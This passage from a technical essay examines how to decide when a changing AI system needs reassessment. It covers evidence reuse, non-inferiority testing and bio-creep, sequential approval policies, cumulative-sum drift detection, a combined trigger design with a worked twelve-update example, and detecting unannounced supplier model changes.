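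Several methods already exist for deciding which parts of an assessment still hold after a change. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes how to mark each element of a safety case for reuse, rechecking or revision. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) adds a category for evidence whose status is unknown, and permits reuse only if the list of dependencies is complete and none of them has changed. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) separates changes to the system, changes in how people use it, and changes in how evaluators score it, because each can undermine a different part of an assessment.

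This measure naturally accumulates across updates. Suppose a safety case rests on 20 test results and each update invalidates two different ones. After five updates, only half the results still apply, and a later update that happens to cancel out an earlier one does not restore them. Repeating a test restores only that result, much as upgrading a wing's requirements restarts the FAA's count for the wing alone. A simple percentage treats all results as equally important, but losing the one test that supports the main claim could be worse than losing nine others.

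In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a detailed version in which the response depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relies on the changed component. This version has not yet been tested in practice.

| Reliance on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Evidence invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
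| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

Twenty patches to a relevant component would each have no effect under this table. Srivastava acknowledges that the method does not model how patches accumulate and advises organisations to set their own limit. A better remedy could be for reviewers to judge the size of a change against the configuration that produced the evidence, instead of against the latest version. The method already requires a record of that exact configuration for each piece of evidence.

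This approach depends on complete lists of dependencies. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, checked how complete such lists are in 714 public machine-learning projects that used a tool that reruns a step only if something on the step's list has changed. They replayed 38,083 updates and found that the tool's rule would avoid 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of updates it would reuse a result even though code or settings behind it had changed, and 31% of the projects had this problem at least once. Steps that evaluate a model were the most prone to this problem. In a manual check of 40 such cases, 36 involved a real missing dependency, and in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result.

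One of the projects estimates house values for property assessments in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its maintainers corrected a line in the script that calculates how fair the valuations are. The script was not on the list of dependencies, so the tool would have kept the old fairness statistics. The maintainers added the missing scripts to the list that August. The replay found 83 errors of this kind in the 264 updates before that change and none in the 141 updates after it.

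Software can find many missing dependencies. When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla added each step's imported code to its dependencies, the share of updates with an outdated result fell from 3.3% to 0.4%, and the share of steps that needed rerunning rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%.

Tracing files in this way does not show how a change to a model's weights will affect its behaviour. In emergent misalignment, training on code can change a model's answers about unrelated subjects, so a developer cannot assume that such training affects only the evidence about coding. A cautious developer would assume that any change to the weights puts all the behavioural evidence in doubt. Even a trivial fine-tune would then reduce the share of valid evidence almost to zero, and the measure would no longer distinguish small changes from large ones.

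Tracing therefore works best for changes around the model, such as a new tool or a different filter. After a change to the weights, the developer has to rerun at least some of the tests to find out which evidence still holds. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that the developer can often still keep the task definitions, scoring methods and evidence about unchanged parts of the system. Lee and colleagues caution that keeping safety cases for the most advanced AI systems continuously up to date would take automation and common standards that developers do not yet have.

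## Testing a long series of small updates

A developer that has measured how much an update changed a model still has to decide whether to accept it. Accepting only proven improvements would rule out many worthwhile updates, such as one that makes a model much cheaper to run without making it worse. Medical researchers face the same problem with treatments that are more convenient than the standard one but no more effective. They use a *non-inferiority test*, which checks whether any loss of effectiveness is smaller than a set margin.

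### Non-inferiority and bio-creep

Researchers start by assuming that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin, and they drop that assumption only if the data make it implausible. Suppose the margin is 3 points and a trial finds a new drug 1 point worse, with a confidence interval from 2.5 points worse to 0.5 points better. The drug passes because the whole interval lies within the margin. A smaller trial with the same average result might have an interval that reaches 4 points worse, and the drug would fail.

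This is stricter than looking for a significant difference and finding none, which is easiest with a small test. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed a sensitive test for significant differences in language models that engineers have compressed or sped up. With about 20,000 questions, it detected a drop of 0.3 percentage points, but they point out that a version that barely passes may still be slightly worse. Ten such versions in a row could lose almost 3 points in total.

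Non-inferiority tests have the same weakness when researchers chain them. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe bio-creep as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the control for the next generation of trials. Writers on AI updates usually cite a 2008 paper by the biostatistician Thomas Fleming for the term.

The size of the margin limits the loss at each step. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically want a new drug to keep at least half of the old one's effect, and they apply a narrower margin if doctors would not accept so large a loss. Under the first rule alone, successive replacements for a drug with an effect of 40 points could have effects of 20, 10 and 5. That chain is very unlikely, because a drug exactly at the margin normally passes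 only about 2.5% of the time. Drugs with smaller losses pass more often, though, and the paper concludes that margins do not prevent degradation on average.

Careless trials make bio-creep worse. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the two groups become more alike. *Through the looking glass* warns that a trial can also produce a pass when it could not have detected a difference. A saturated AI test can pass an update for the same reason.

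The remedy that *A victim of its own progress* proposes for migraine drugs restores a fixed reference by basing the margin partly on the original trials against placebo, and not only on the latest comparison between two drugs.

### Approval policies for medical AI

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer repeatedly updating medical AI under rules that a regulator had approved in advance. At each time point the manufacturer proposes a new version, which joins a pool of candidates. As monitoring data accumulate, the approval policy either accepts a candidate or keeps the current version. Statisticians call this *online hypothesis testing*, where tests arrive one after another and each decision comes before the later tests are known. The aim is to control errors over the whole sequence.

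The simulated programs diagnosed a condition. Feng and colleagues scored them on sensitivity (the share of affected patients they detect) and specificity (the share of unaffected patients they clear). An update was acceptable if it was at most 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one. They compared six policies:

- *Fixed* keeps the original version forever.
- *Blind* approves everything.
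- *Reset* tests each candidate against the latest approved version.
- *Baseline* tests each candidate against the original.
- *BAC* and *BABR* test each candidate against every version approved so far, and are named after the error rates they control.

BAC stands for *Bad Approval Count*, the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent time points. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. A series of small declines, each acceptable on its own, therefore leads to a bad approval once the total decline is too large. In the simulations, the BAC policy had to keep the count below 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. Each new set of tests uses up part of that allowance, which becomes available again when the tests drop out of the window.

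BABR stands for *Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios*, and it is more lenient towards a manufacturer that keeps improving its product. A *benchmark* is an approved version that has proved better than the previous benchmark. The bad approval ratio is

expected bad approvals / (1 + expected new benchmarks)

and the bad benchmark ratio has the same denominator, with wrongly named benchmarks on top. Every new benchmark gives the policy more room for error. Feng and colleagues did not divide by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate it by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

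In one simulation, the proposed versions slowly deteriorated. Each was 0.025 worse than the one before on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other. The measure that worsened alternated, so every two updates lowered both by 0.0125. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 time points, then alternately worsened and improved for ten time points at a time. The table shows the average sensitivity of the final approved version over 50 runs.

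| Policy | Steady deterioration | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Blind | Not shown | 0.71 |
| Reset | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Baseline | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| BAC | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BABR | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Under steady deterioration, Reset approved about nine updates and lost 7 points of sensitivity, an example of bio-creep, while Baseline lost only 1 point. But Baseline did badly in the other simulation because it compared candidates only with the original. Once the program had improved well beyond the original, a version could lose most of that improvement and still compare well. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because they also compared candidates with the best version so far.

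This protection also delays good updates. When the manufacturer retrained on more and more data, so that most updates were good, Blind had an average sensitivity of 0.92 over the whole period, against about 0.83 for BAC and BABR. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 0.95, so the difference came from the delay. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without becoming very slow. They suggest that experts could analyse the product thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

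### Changing data and reused tests

These guarantees assume that patients stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues let the relative merits of the versions change over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, while the original version would have had 0.77. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) therefore proposes a method that learns which approval policy to follow. The method runs several policies side by side, from blind approval to repeated testing, and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. It can also abstain and leave a case to someone else, for a fixed penalty. If the data do not shift too abruptly, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a margin.

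In ten years of intensive care records, the average loss of a mortality model that nobody updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Feng's method kept the average at about 0.08. Blindly approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075, but only because the updates happened to be good. The method's guarantee covers the average over time, so it still allows bad periods. The method also needs a steady supply of cases with known outcomes.

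Such data are expensive, so developers often reuse one test set. They learn a little about the test set from each result and can end up fitting their updates to it. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tried 50 changes to a model that was already the best possible, using the same 100 test cases. The naive procedure, which allowed a 10% chance of error on each test, approved at least one inferior change 75% of the time. By the end, it indicated that the model's ability to rank positive cases above negative ones had improved by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

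The corrected procedures kept the chance of approving any bad update to 10%. The developer learns only whether each update passed, which limits how much they can learn from the test set. But 15 updates can produce 32,767 combinations of earlier verdicts and next tests, and dividing the 10% equally among them makes each test very hard to pass. The better procedures carry the unused error allowance forward after each approval and account for the similarity between successive versions. In a simulation with mostly good updates, they approved an average of 5 or more of the 15, compared with 2 under equal division.

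### Agents that update themselves

Researchers have recently extended these methods to language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and procedures. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, studied agents that analyse data and decide, for example, whether a new feature in an app increases sales. Small risks of a wrong approval add up over many updates, as small risks of a hidden fault do: if every proposed version were unsafe and had a 5% chance of slipping through its test, the chance that at least one got through would reach 64% after 20 updates. Their solution is to make the tests gradually stricter. Apart from a small reserve, update number r may use only

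6δ / (π²r²)

of a lifetime error allowance δ. These shares add up to δ however many updates follow. Each version has to keep its rate of false positives below a fixed limit on newly simulated data, and a fixed reference analysis makes the comparison cheaper.

The target was a false positive rate of 5%. Without validation, the sales agent's rate reached 18.3%. Under a rule that accepted a version if it was better than the current one at detecting real effects, the rate reached 81.7%, because the rule did not check false positives. With the lifetime allowance, the rate never exceeded 4.4%, and the agent kept 96% of the detection ability that ideally chosen updates would have given it. The guarantee covers only the situations that the developers simulate, so it suits statistical decisions, where they can generate data with a known right answer, much better than open-ended conversation.

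*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that reuse one benchmark. Its method reveals only which candidate passed, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. This reduced the share of accepted updates that were not real improvements from as much as 20.7% to zero. Because each accepted update must be better than the last, bio-creep cannot occur on the measured score, barring a test error. However, the method would also reject a cheaper version that was only as good as the current one.

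Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead allow each update a small loss and limit the expected share of accepted updates that lose more. In their experiments, 2.78% of accepted updates were inferior, compared with 45.59% when the agent kept every version with a higher score. However, they compare each candidate with the version in use, so a long series of losses just within the allowed amount would not violate the limit. No such series occurred in their experiments, where the largest fall from an earlier peak averaged less than 0.05 points.

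### The cumulative sum test

A developer can also look for drift in the whole sequence of scores. The standard method is the *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) traces to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. Factories use it to notice when a machine has gone slightly out of adjustment. Let xₜ be the score of version t, μ₀ the score of the reference version, and k an allowance for differences too small to matter. Starting from S₀ = 0, the developer calculates

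Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

and investigates when Sₜ reaches a limit h. Scores well above the reference push the sum up, and scores near or below it bring the sum back towards zero.

Suppose a harm score rises by 0.5 points with every update and is measured without error. The developer could use a 3-point test against the predecessor, a 3-point test against a fixed reference, or a cumulative sum with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5.

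| Update | Rise over predecessor | Rise over reference | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0: alarm |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3.0: alarm | |

The test against the predecessor never fires. The cumulative sum fires one update before the fixed comparison, but that lead depends on the chosen limits. The cumulative sum has a clearer advantage when a score rises a little and stays there. If the score rose 1.5 points once and then held steady, the fixed comparison, with its 3-point limit, would never fire, while the cumulative sum would grow by 1 point per update and fire at the fifth update.

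The cumulative sum measures how strong the evidence of a rise is, not how large the rise is. After five updates the total change is 2.5 points, but the sum is 5 because it counts the early increases again with every later version. The developer has to look at the score itself to see the size of the rise.

### False alarms and delay

Real scores are noisy. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice on the same questions, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Noise matters most for small updates. In tests of conventional prediction models, Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found that updates that appeared to gain half a point or less brought no real improvement in 38% to 64% of cases, compared with at most 4% when the apparent gain was more than 2 points.

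The next table shows how often each test would fire if the harm score never changed. It assumes that the measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the developer knows the reference score exactly.

| Test | Updates per false alarm, typical error 1 point | Typical error 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points over predecessor | 59 | 7 |
| 3 points over reference | 741 | 15 |
| Cumulative sum, limit 5 | About 930 | About 27 |
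| Cumulative sum, limit 10 | Over 100,000 | About 140 |

The predecessor test does worst because both of the scores it compares contain errors. With a typical error of 1 point, it fires on about 4% of updates when the score is rising by 0.5 per update and on about 2% when the score isn't changing, so an alarm is little evidence of drift. The other two tests still detect the drift, but no longer at a predictable update. The fixed comparison fires by the fifth update almost half the time, and the cumulative sum does so more than half the time.

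Raising the limit of the cumulative sum from 5 to 10 makes false alarms much rarer, but in the noise-free example it delays the alarm from the fifth update to the seventh. The longer delay is usually worth accepting. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the classical result that, for one standard form of the test, a limit of log γ guarantees an average of at least γ observations before a false alarm. Adding 0.7 to the limit therefore doubles the guaranteed average. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) notes that the delay in detecting a real shift grows at most in proportion to the limit.

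An error in the reference score is more serious because it does not average out. If the developer measures the reference 1 point too low, every unchanged version seems 1 point worse. The cumulative sum then grows by about half a point per update and raises a false alarm after about ten updates. The reference version is therefore worth measuring many times before the developer relies on its score.

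No alarm setting works everywhere. *KAISEN* (2026) tried three alarm limits on 48 runs of clinical risk models with artificial drift, and none detected the drift in every run. Its average delays also leave out the runs in which a strict limit missed the drift, which makes strict limits look faster than they are. The paper recommends no default, because a hospital first has to decide how many false alarms it can accept. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a cumulative sum rule, tuned on GPT-4o-mini, to look for drift within long conversations. Applied unchanged to two other models, the rule detected drift in 6 of 18 conversations with one and 1 of 18 with the other. A developer that updates its model may likewise need to check that its alarm settings still work.

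### When the reference keeps moving

How well a cumulative sum detects accumulated change depends on its reference value. If the developer replaces μ₀ with the predecessor's score, each update in the example adds 0.5, the allowance subtracts 0.5, and the sum stays at zero.

Less obvious ways of refreshing the baseline also hide slow drift. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* notes that drift detectors in machine learning most often use the average of all observations so far, including the latest. In the example, that average rises half as fast as the harm score, so a test with a 3-point threshold triggers only at the twelfth update, when the score is 6 points above where it started. If the baseline is the average of the previous four versions, the gap never exceeds 1.25 points and the test never triggers.

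Recent proposals still compare each update with the version before it. *RADE* (2026) usefully recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests, but it measures drift as the share of requests that two consecutive versions handle differently. A developer could use the same requests to calculate this share between the current version and the reference version.

A developer that has kept the scores of all its versions can also test for a trend, which can reveal a consistent direction in changes that are each too small to distinguish from noise. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) tested for one in the values reflected in 22 versions from six model families. A shared trend as strong as the one it found would appear only about 1.3% of the time if the order of the versions made no difference.

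## Building a trigger that counts accumulated change

A cumulative sum test can reveal a slow rise in a score, but someone has to keep the reference fixed, notice which changes belong together and order the reassessment. Most of the rules this requires already exist in vehicle regulation, aviation or the early policies of AI companies, but no single trigger for AI systems combines them yet.

The closest research is on *dynamic safety cases*, which engineers keep revising for as long as a system is in use. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced them with an example from aviation. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts them with traditional safety cases, which engineers finish at the design stage. On the traditional view, an argument that needs updating after the system enters service was invalid to begin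 with. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) links measurements of a system's safety performance to its safety case. Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea of dynamic safety cases to frontier AI in 2024, and Lee and colleagues want to connect an AI system's safety claims to live measurements.

A dynamic safety case still needs a fixed reference version, because engineers could otherwise keep revising the argument one small step at a time.

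### What vehicle rules already require

Vehicle regulators have gone further than most in recording small changes. UN Regulation 156 (2021) requires manufacturers to document the purpose of every software update, the systems it may affect, and the configuration of approved systems before and after it. Manufacturers must also check whether the update adds or alters functions compared with the approved vehicle type, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. Because the approved type is a fixed reference, this check should catch a driving aid that gains new functions over ten updates.

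The regulation sets no numerical limit on accumulated change. The manufacturer first judges whether a change affects the vehicle's technical performance or the required documentation. If it does, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which decides whether to ask for new tests. The manufacturer's update process needs a certificate that lasts at most three years, but the vehicles' approvals stay valid even if the certificate expires.

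UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, sets no threshold below which an update can skip reassessment. UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* explains that the safety case must argue that the original vehicle and each software update are safe enough, using analysis, simulation and road tests. GlobalSpec's description of the standard's scope also includes changes in the vehicle's environment, which a comparison of versions would miss. Small changes could still add up unnoticed if a manufacturer justified each update mainly by its similarity to the one before. Independent assessment, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* describes alongside self-assessment, gives someone else a chance to notice the accumulated change.

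### A combined design

For an AI system, the developer would start by keeping a runnable copy of the reference version, including its weights, prompts, tools, filters, permissions and memory. Old scores alone are not enough, because the developer will also need to test the old version on new questions.

The developer would then record every change, however trivial, with its date, its purpose and the assumptions in the safety case that it affects. Nobody can tell in advance which trivial changes will turn out to be related.

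Two limits apply to the measured risk. The *net limit* triggers a full reassessment when the risk has risen by a set amount since the reference version. The *total limit* applies to the combined size of all rises and falls. Because noise inflates this total, reaching the limit first triggers a smaller check, in which the developer compares the current version's individual answers with the reference version's. If they disagree more than two runs of the reference version do, the developer carries out a full reassessment. Otherwise, the developer keeps the same reference version and repeats the comparison after the same amount of further change.

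Reviewers would assess related changes as a group. Changes are related if one depends on another, if they serve the same purpose, or if they affect the same assumption. Aviation uses the first two tests. AI systems also need the third, because a memory feature and a permission may affect the same assumption even if they come from teams with different aims.

A time limit of, say, six months is the backstop. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why one kind of trigger is not enough, using the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then alters daily. By March the system may be substantially different, even though the company judged each change immaterial. Event-based triggers depend on the company's judgement of each change, while fixed intervals can fall behind a system that changes every day.

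Only a full reassessment resets the counts. The assessors can reuse evidence that still applies, but they must examine every claim and judge the system against a fixed ceiling on risk. If they checked only whether it was much worse than the last reference version, risk could still build up from one reassessment to the next. Raising the ceiling or a limit would need the same approval as a full reassessment, to keep the standard from drifting.

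Finally, someone who did not make the change would decide whether changes are related and whether the trigger has fired. Srivastava similarly proposes that, for systems that could do serious harm, the person who authorises use must not own the evaluation or the business. An outside body would be more independent, but an internal reviewer is more realistic for monthly updates. Lee and colleagues propose a registry of verified safety cases, which would let oversight bodies trace such decisions later.

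Some parts of this design have a track record, but the combination is untested.

| Part | Already in use or tried | Only proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference version | FDA device rules; UN Regulation 156; Anthropic's 2024 policy | Keeping a whole agent, with its tools and memory, in working order |
| Record of every change | Regulation 156 | Linking each change to the assumptions it touches |
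| Net limit | Companies' limits on effective compute, since dropped | A limit on the measured risk of the whole system |
| Total limit | Not as a reassessment trigger in the aviation, device or nuclear rules | The limit and the comparison of answers that follows |
| Grouping | FAA and EPA | Grouping by shared assumption |
| Time limit | Anthropic's 2024 policy; the EU code of practice | Using it together with all the other parts |
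| Reset only after full reassessment | Anthropic's 2024 policy | Applying this to prompts, tools and permissions |
| Independent decision | FAA and vehicle authorities, for changes that reach them | A decision-maker separate from the AI team for every update |

### Twelve updates and four triggers

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that helps its customer service staff, and updates the agent once a month. The agent's risk score is the percentage of hazardous test requests it carries out, which was 10% at the last full assessment. The safety case assumes that customers' private details cannot leave the company unless a staff member has read the message containing them.

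The company could use one of four triggers:

- The per-change trigger fires if one update raises the score by at least 3 points.
- The time limit fires six months after the last full assessment.
- The net-change trigger fires when the score is at least 5 points above the reference version.
- The combined design has the same net and time limits and a total limit of 10 points, and also fires if a group of related changes breaks an assumption.

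For simplicity, the tests have no measurement error, and every reassessment approves the system as it is. The last three columns count from the most recent full assessment under the trigger named.

| Update | What changes | Change in score | Net-change trigger | Combined: net | Combined: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights: training on company documents | +2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Tool: drafts emails for staff to send | +0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
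| 3 | Prompt: shorter answers | +1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Memory: keeps customers' details between tasks | +0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | Permission: sends routine reminders unread | +0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5: fires on grouping | 4.5 |
| 6 | Weights: training on recent cases | +1.5 | 6.0: fires | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | Prompt: fewer refusals | +2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | Weights: safety training | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
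| 9 | Weights: training on new products | +2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 10 | Weights: more safety training | −2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 10.5: fires |
| 11 | Tool: edits spreadsheets | +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | Prompt: friendlier tone | +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

| Trigger | Fires at update | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Per change | Never | The largest single rise is 2.5 points |
| Time limit | 6 and 12 | Six months have passed each time |
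| Net change | 6 | The score is 6 points above the reference version |
| Combined | 5 and 10 | Related changes break an assumption; later, the total passes 10 points |

The per-change trigger never fires, although the score ends the year at 17.5%.

Updates 4 and 5 show why grouping is useful. The agent can safely remember private details while staff read every email, and it can safely send reminders that staff haven't read if it has no private details to include. With both changes, it could put one customer's details in a reminder to another customer. The score barely changes because few test requests cover this case. The combined design catches the problem before the company releases update 5 because both changes affect the same assumption.

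The net-change trigger catches the steady rise at update 6. Its count is back to zero at update 10, after two rounds of ordinary changes and two of safety training. The combined design reaches its total limit at that point, and the company compares individual answers. If it finds that many have changed, including some about refunds and complaints that the risk score does not cover, a full reassessment follows.

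The plain time limit does fairly well here, producing as many reassessments as the combined design with a delay of one or two months. But this depends on the pace of updates. If the company made the same twelve updates weekly, all of them would be in service before the first six-month assessment, whereas the combined design would still trigger reassessments at the fifth and tenth. In a year with few updates, the combined design's own time limit would trigger more of the reassessments.

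### Cost and false alarms

Full reassessments are expensive, partly because the elements of a safety case depend on one another. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change to a safety case requires many others. *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* (Jaradat and Bate, 2016) warns that even seemingly minor changes can have a major impact. The dependence between elements is therefore also a reason not to ignore minor changes.

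The developer can save effort by choosing which evidence to renew first. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) ranks this evidence by the resources needed to renew it and its importance to safety. Software can rerun the checks that need few resources, leaving engineers to concentrate on the complex or high-impact ones. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* adds that the extent of retesting should depend on the stakes, how opaque the change is and how broad a claim the developer wants to make. For example, an agent that summarises meetings does not need the same retesting design as one that can move money.

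In the invented year, the combined design requires no more full reassessments than a six-month limit. Most of its extra cost comes from the monthly work of recording changes, testing the whole system and looking for related changes. A company that cannot afford this could start with a preserved reference version, a net limit and a time limit, but it would not catch the email problem until update 6.

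The total limit is the part most likely to cause false alarms. If each score had a typical error of 1 point, two scores of an unaltered system would differ by about 1.1 points on average, so the total would reach 10 after about nine updates even if nothing had changed. With sixteen times as many test questions, the typical error would fall to a quarter of a point, and the total would take about 35 updates to reach 10. A false alarm normally leads only to a comparison of answers, because that check comes before any full reassessment.

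### Urgent fixes

A trigger that delays security fixes can make a system less safe. Update 10, for example, reduces the agent's harmful compliance but also takes the total over the limit. If the company held it back for a reassessment, the less safe version would stay in service.

Under Srivastava's framework, evidence that needs retesting can still support the system's existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but it cannot support expanding the system's authority. A developer could likewise release an urgent fix immediately and finish the assessment within, say, 30 days, provided the fix adds no new tools or permissions. The developer would still record the fix and count it towards both limits. The developer could also return to the reference version without a new assessment, as long as the system's users and surroundings had not changed in ways that matter.

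Teams would be tempted to label ordinary updates as urgent, so the independent decision-maker should confirm the label. If a team misses the assessment deadline, stopping all non-urgent updates until the assessment is finished would put pressure on the team without exposing users to the original fault. Withdrawing the fix would be a poor penalty because it would bring that fault back.

### Arbitrary limits and ways around them

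The choice of 5 points rather than 4 or 6 is arbitrary. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes separate triggers for changes in a model's capabilities, its general behaviour and the components around it, and also offers its numerical thresholds only as illustrations. But a developer can at least derive the limit from the safety case. If the case shows that a risk score of up to 20% is acceptable and the model scores 10%, a limit of 5 points uses half of the 10-point margin and leaves the rest for measurement error and the time that a reassessment takes.

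The limit should shrink as the margin does. After the reassessment at update 10, with the score at 16%, another 5 points would take it past the ceiling. A limit of half the remaining margin would be 2 points. If the company in the example had used this rule from the start, its limit after update 5 would have been 2.75 points, and the combined design would have fired at update 7, with the score at 18%. Unlike a nuclear operator, the company would recalculate the margin only after a full reassessment.

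A developer gains nothing by splitting an update into smaller ones when the limit applies to net change, and grouping updates makes it harder to hide how they fit together. A developer could still hold the score at 4.9 points above the reference version, but if the limit comes from the safety case, that score is within the accepted margin. The time limit also ensures that someone eventually looks at the system anyway.

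Kwon and Casper point out that one assessed internal system can branch into several variants, each of which then changes separately. Every variant should inherit the reference version and the counts of the system it came from. Otherwise, a developer could reset both by launching a variant as a new product.

Training to the test is harder to prevent. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a developer's system may do well on a fixed set of tests while its behaviour drifts in ways the tests don't cover. They suggest changing the tests regularly and letting qualified outsiders use private tests, though they expect this only to reduce the problem.

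### Missing versions and unannounced changes by suppliers

Developers that control their own models can usually preserve an old version. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents and keeps old versions available. An agent is harder to preserve because its tools may rely on websites and services that change. The developer can record the responses from those sites and services and replay them to the old and new versions, but the recording will not cover new actions the later version takes.

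Companies that use another company's model may have no old version to compare with. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how language models chose startup investments when the founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after four models were tested in September 2025, two had been retired and another was no longer available by the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes or retirement, and they missed the promised period in both cases Facchini could check.

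If the old version is gone, the customer can still give the new model the old questions and have the same judge grade its answers and the old model's stored answers. This is only a partial substitute, since the old model cannot answer new questions. The customer should therefore schedule a full reassessment promptly and use the version that passes as the new reference.

Unannounced changes are worse because the customer does not know to make a comparison. Facchini proposes tying new audits to changes in the model instead of fixed intervals, and requiring providers to announce those changes. Until providers reliably do so, customers still need scheduled reassessments to catch changes they were not told about. Version names help only to a limited extent. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers they examined used dated or versioned names, but none let outsiders verify that the model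 in service was the one in the published safety evaluation.

Customers can detect some changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends a model a single letter and records the probabilities it gives to possible next words or word fragments. A shift in the average probabilities suggests that the provider has changed something. In tests on small open models, the method could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found over 30 likely changes.

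The method works only where a provider reveals the probabilities, and 23% of the services reachable through one large gateway did so. It also cannot distinguish a new safety filter from a harmless hardware change. Repeating ordinary tests covers more services but is less conclusive. In *Test Before You Deploy*, code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day, which might indicate an unannounced change or the model's normal variation.

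A customer that detects an unexplained change should treat it as an update of unknown size and rerun its own safety tests against the stored reference answers. It can prepare by negotiating a contract that requires the supplier to keep the assessed version available for a fixed period, give notice of changes and allow testing. The permission to test may need explicit wording, because Abraham and Bucknall judged that the terms of six of the nine providers restricted benchmarking or could discourage it.
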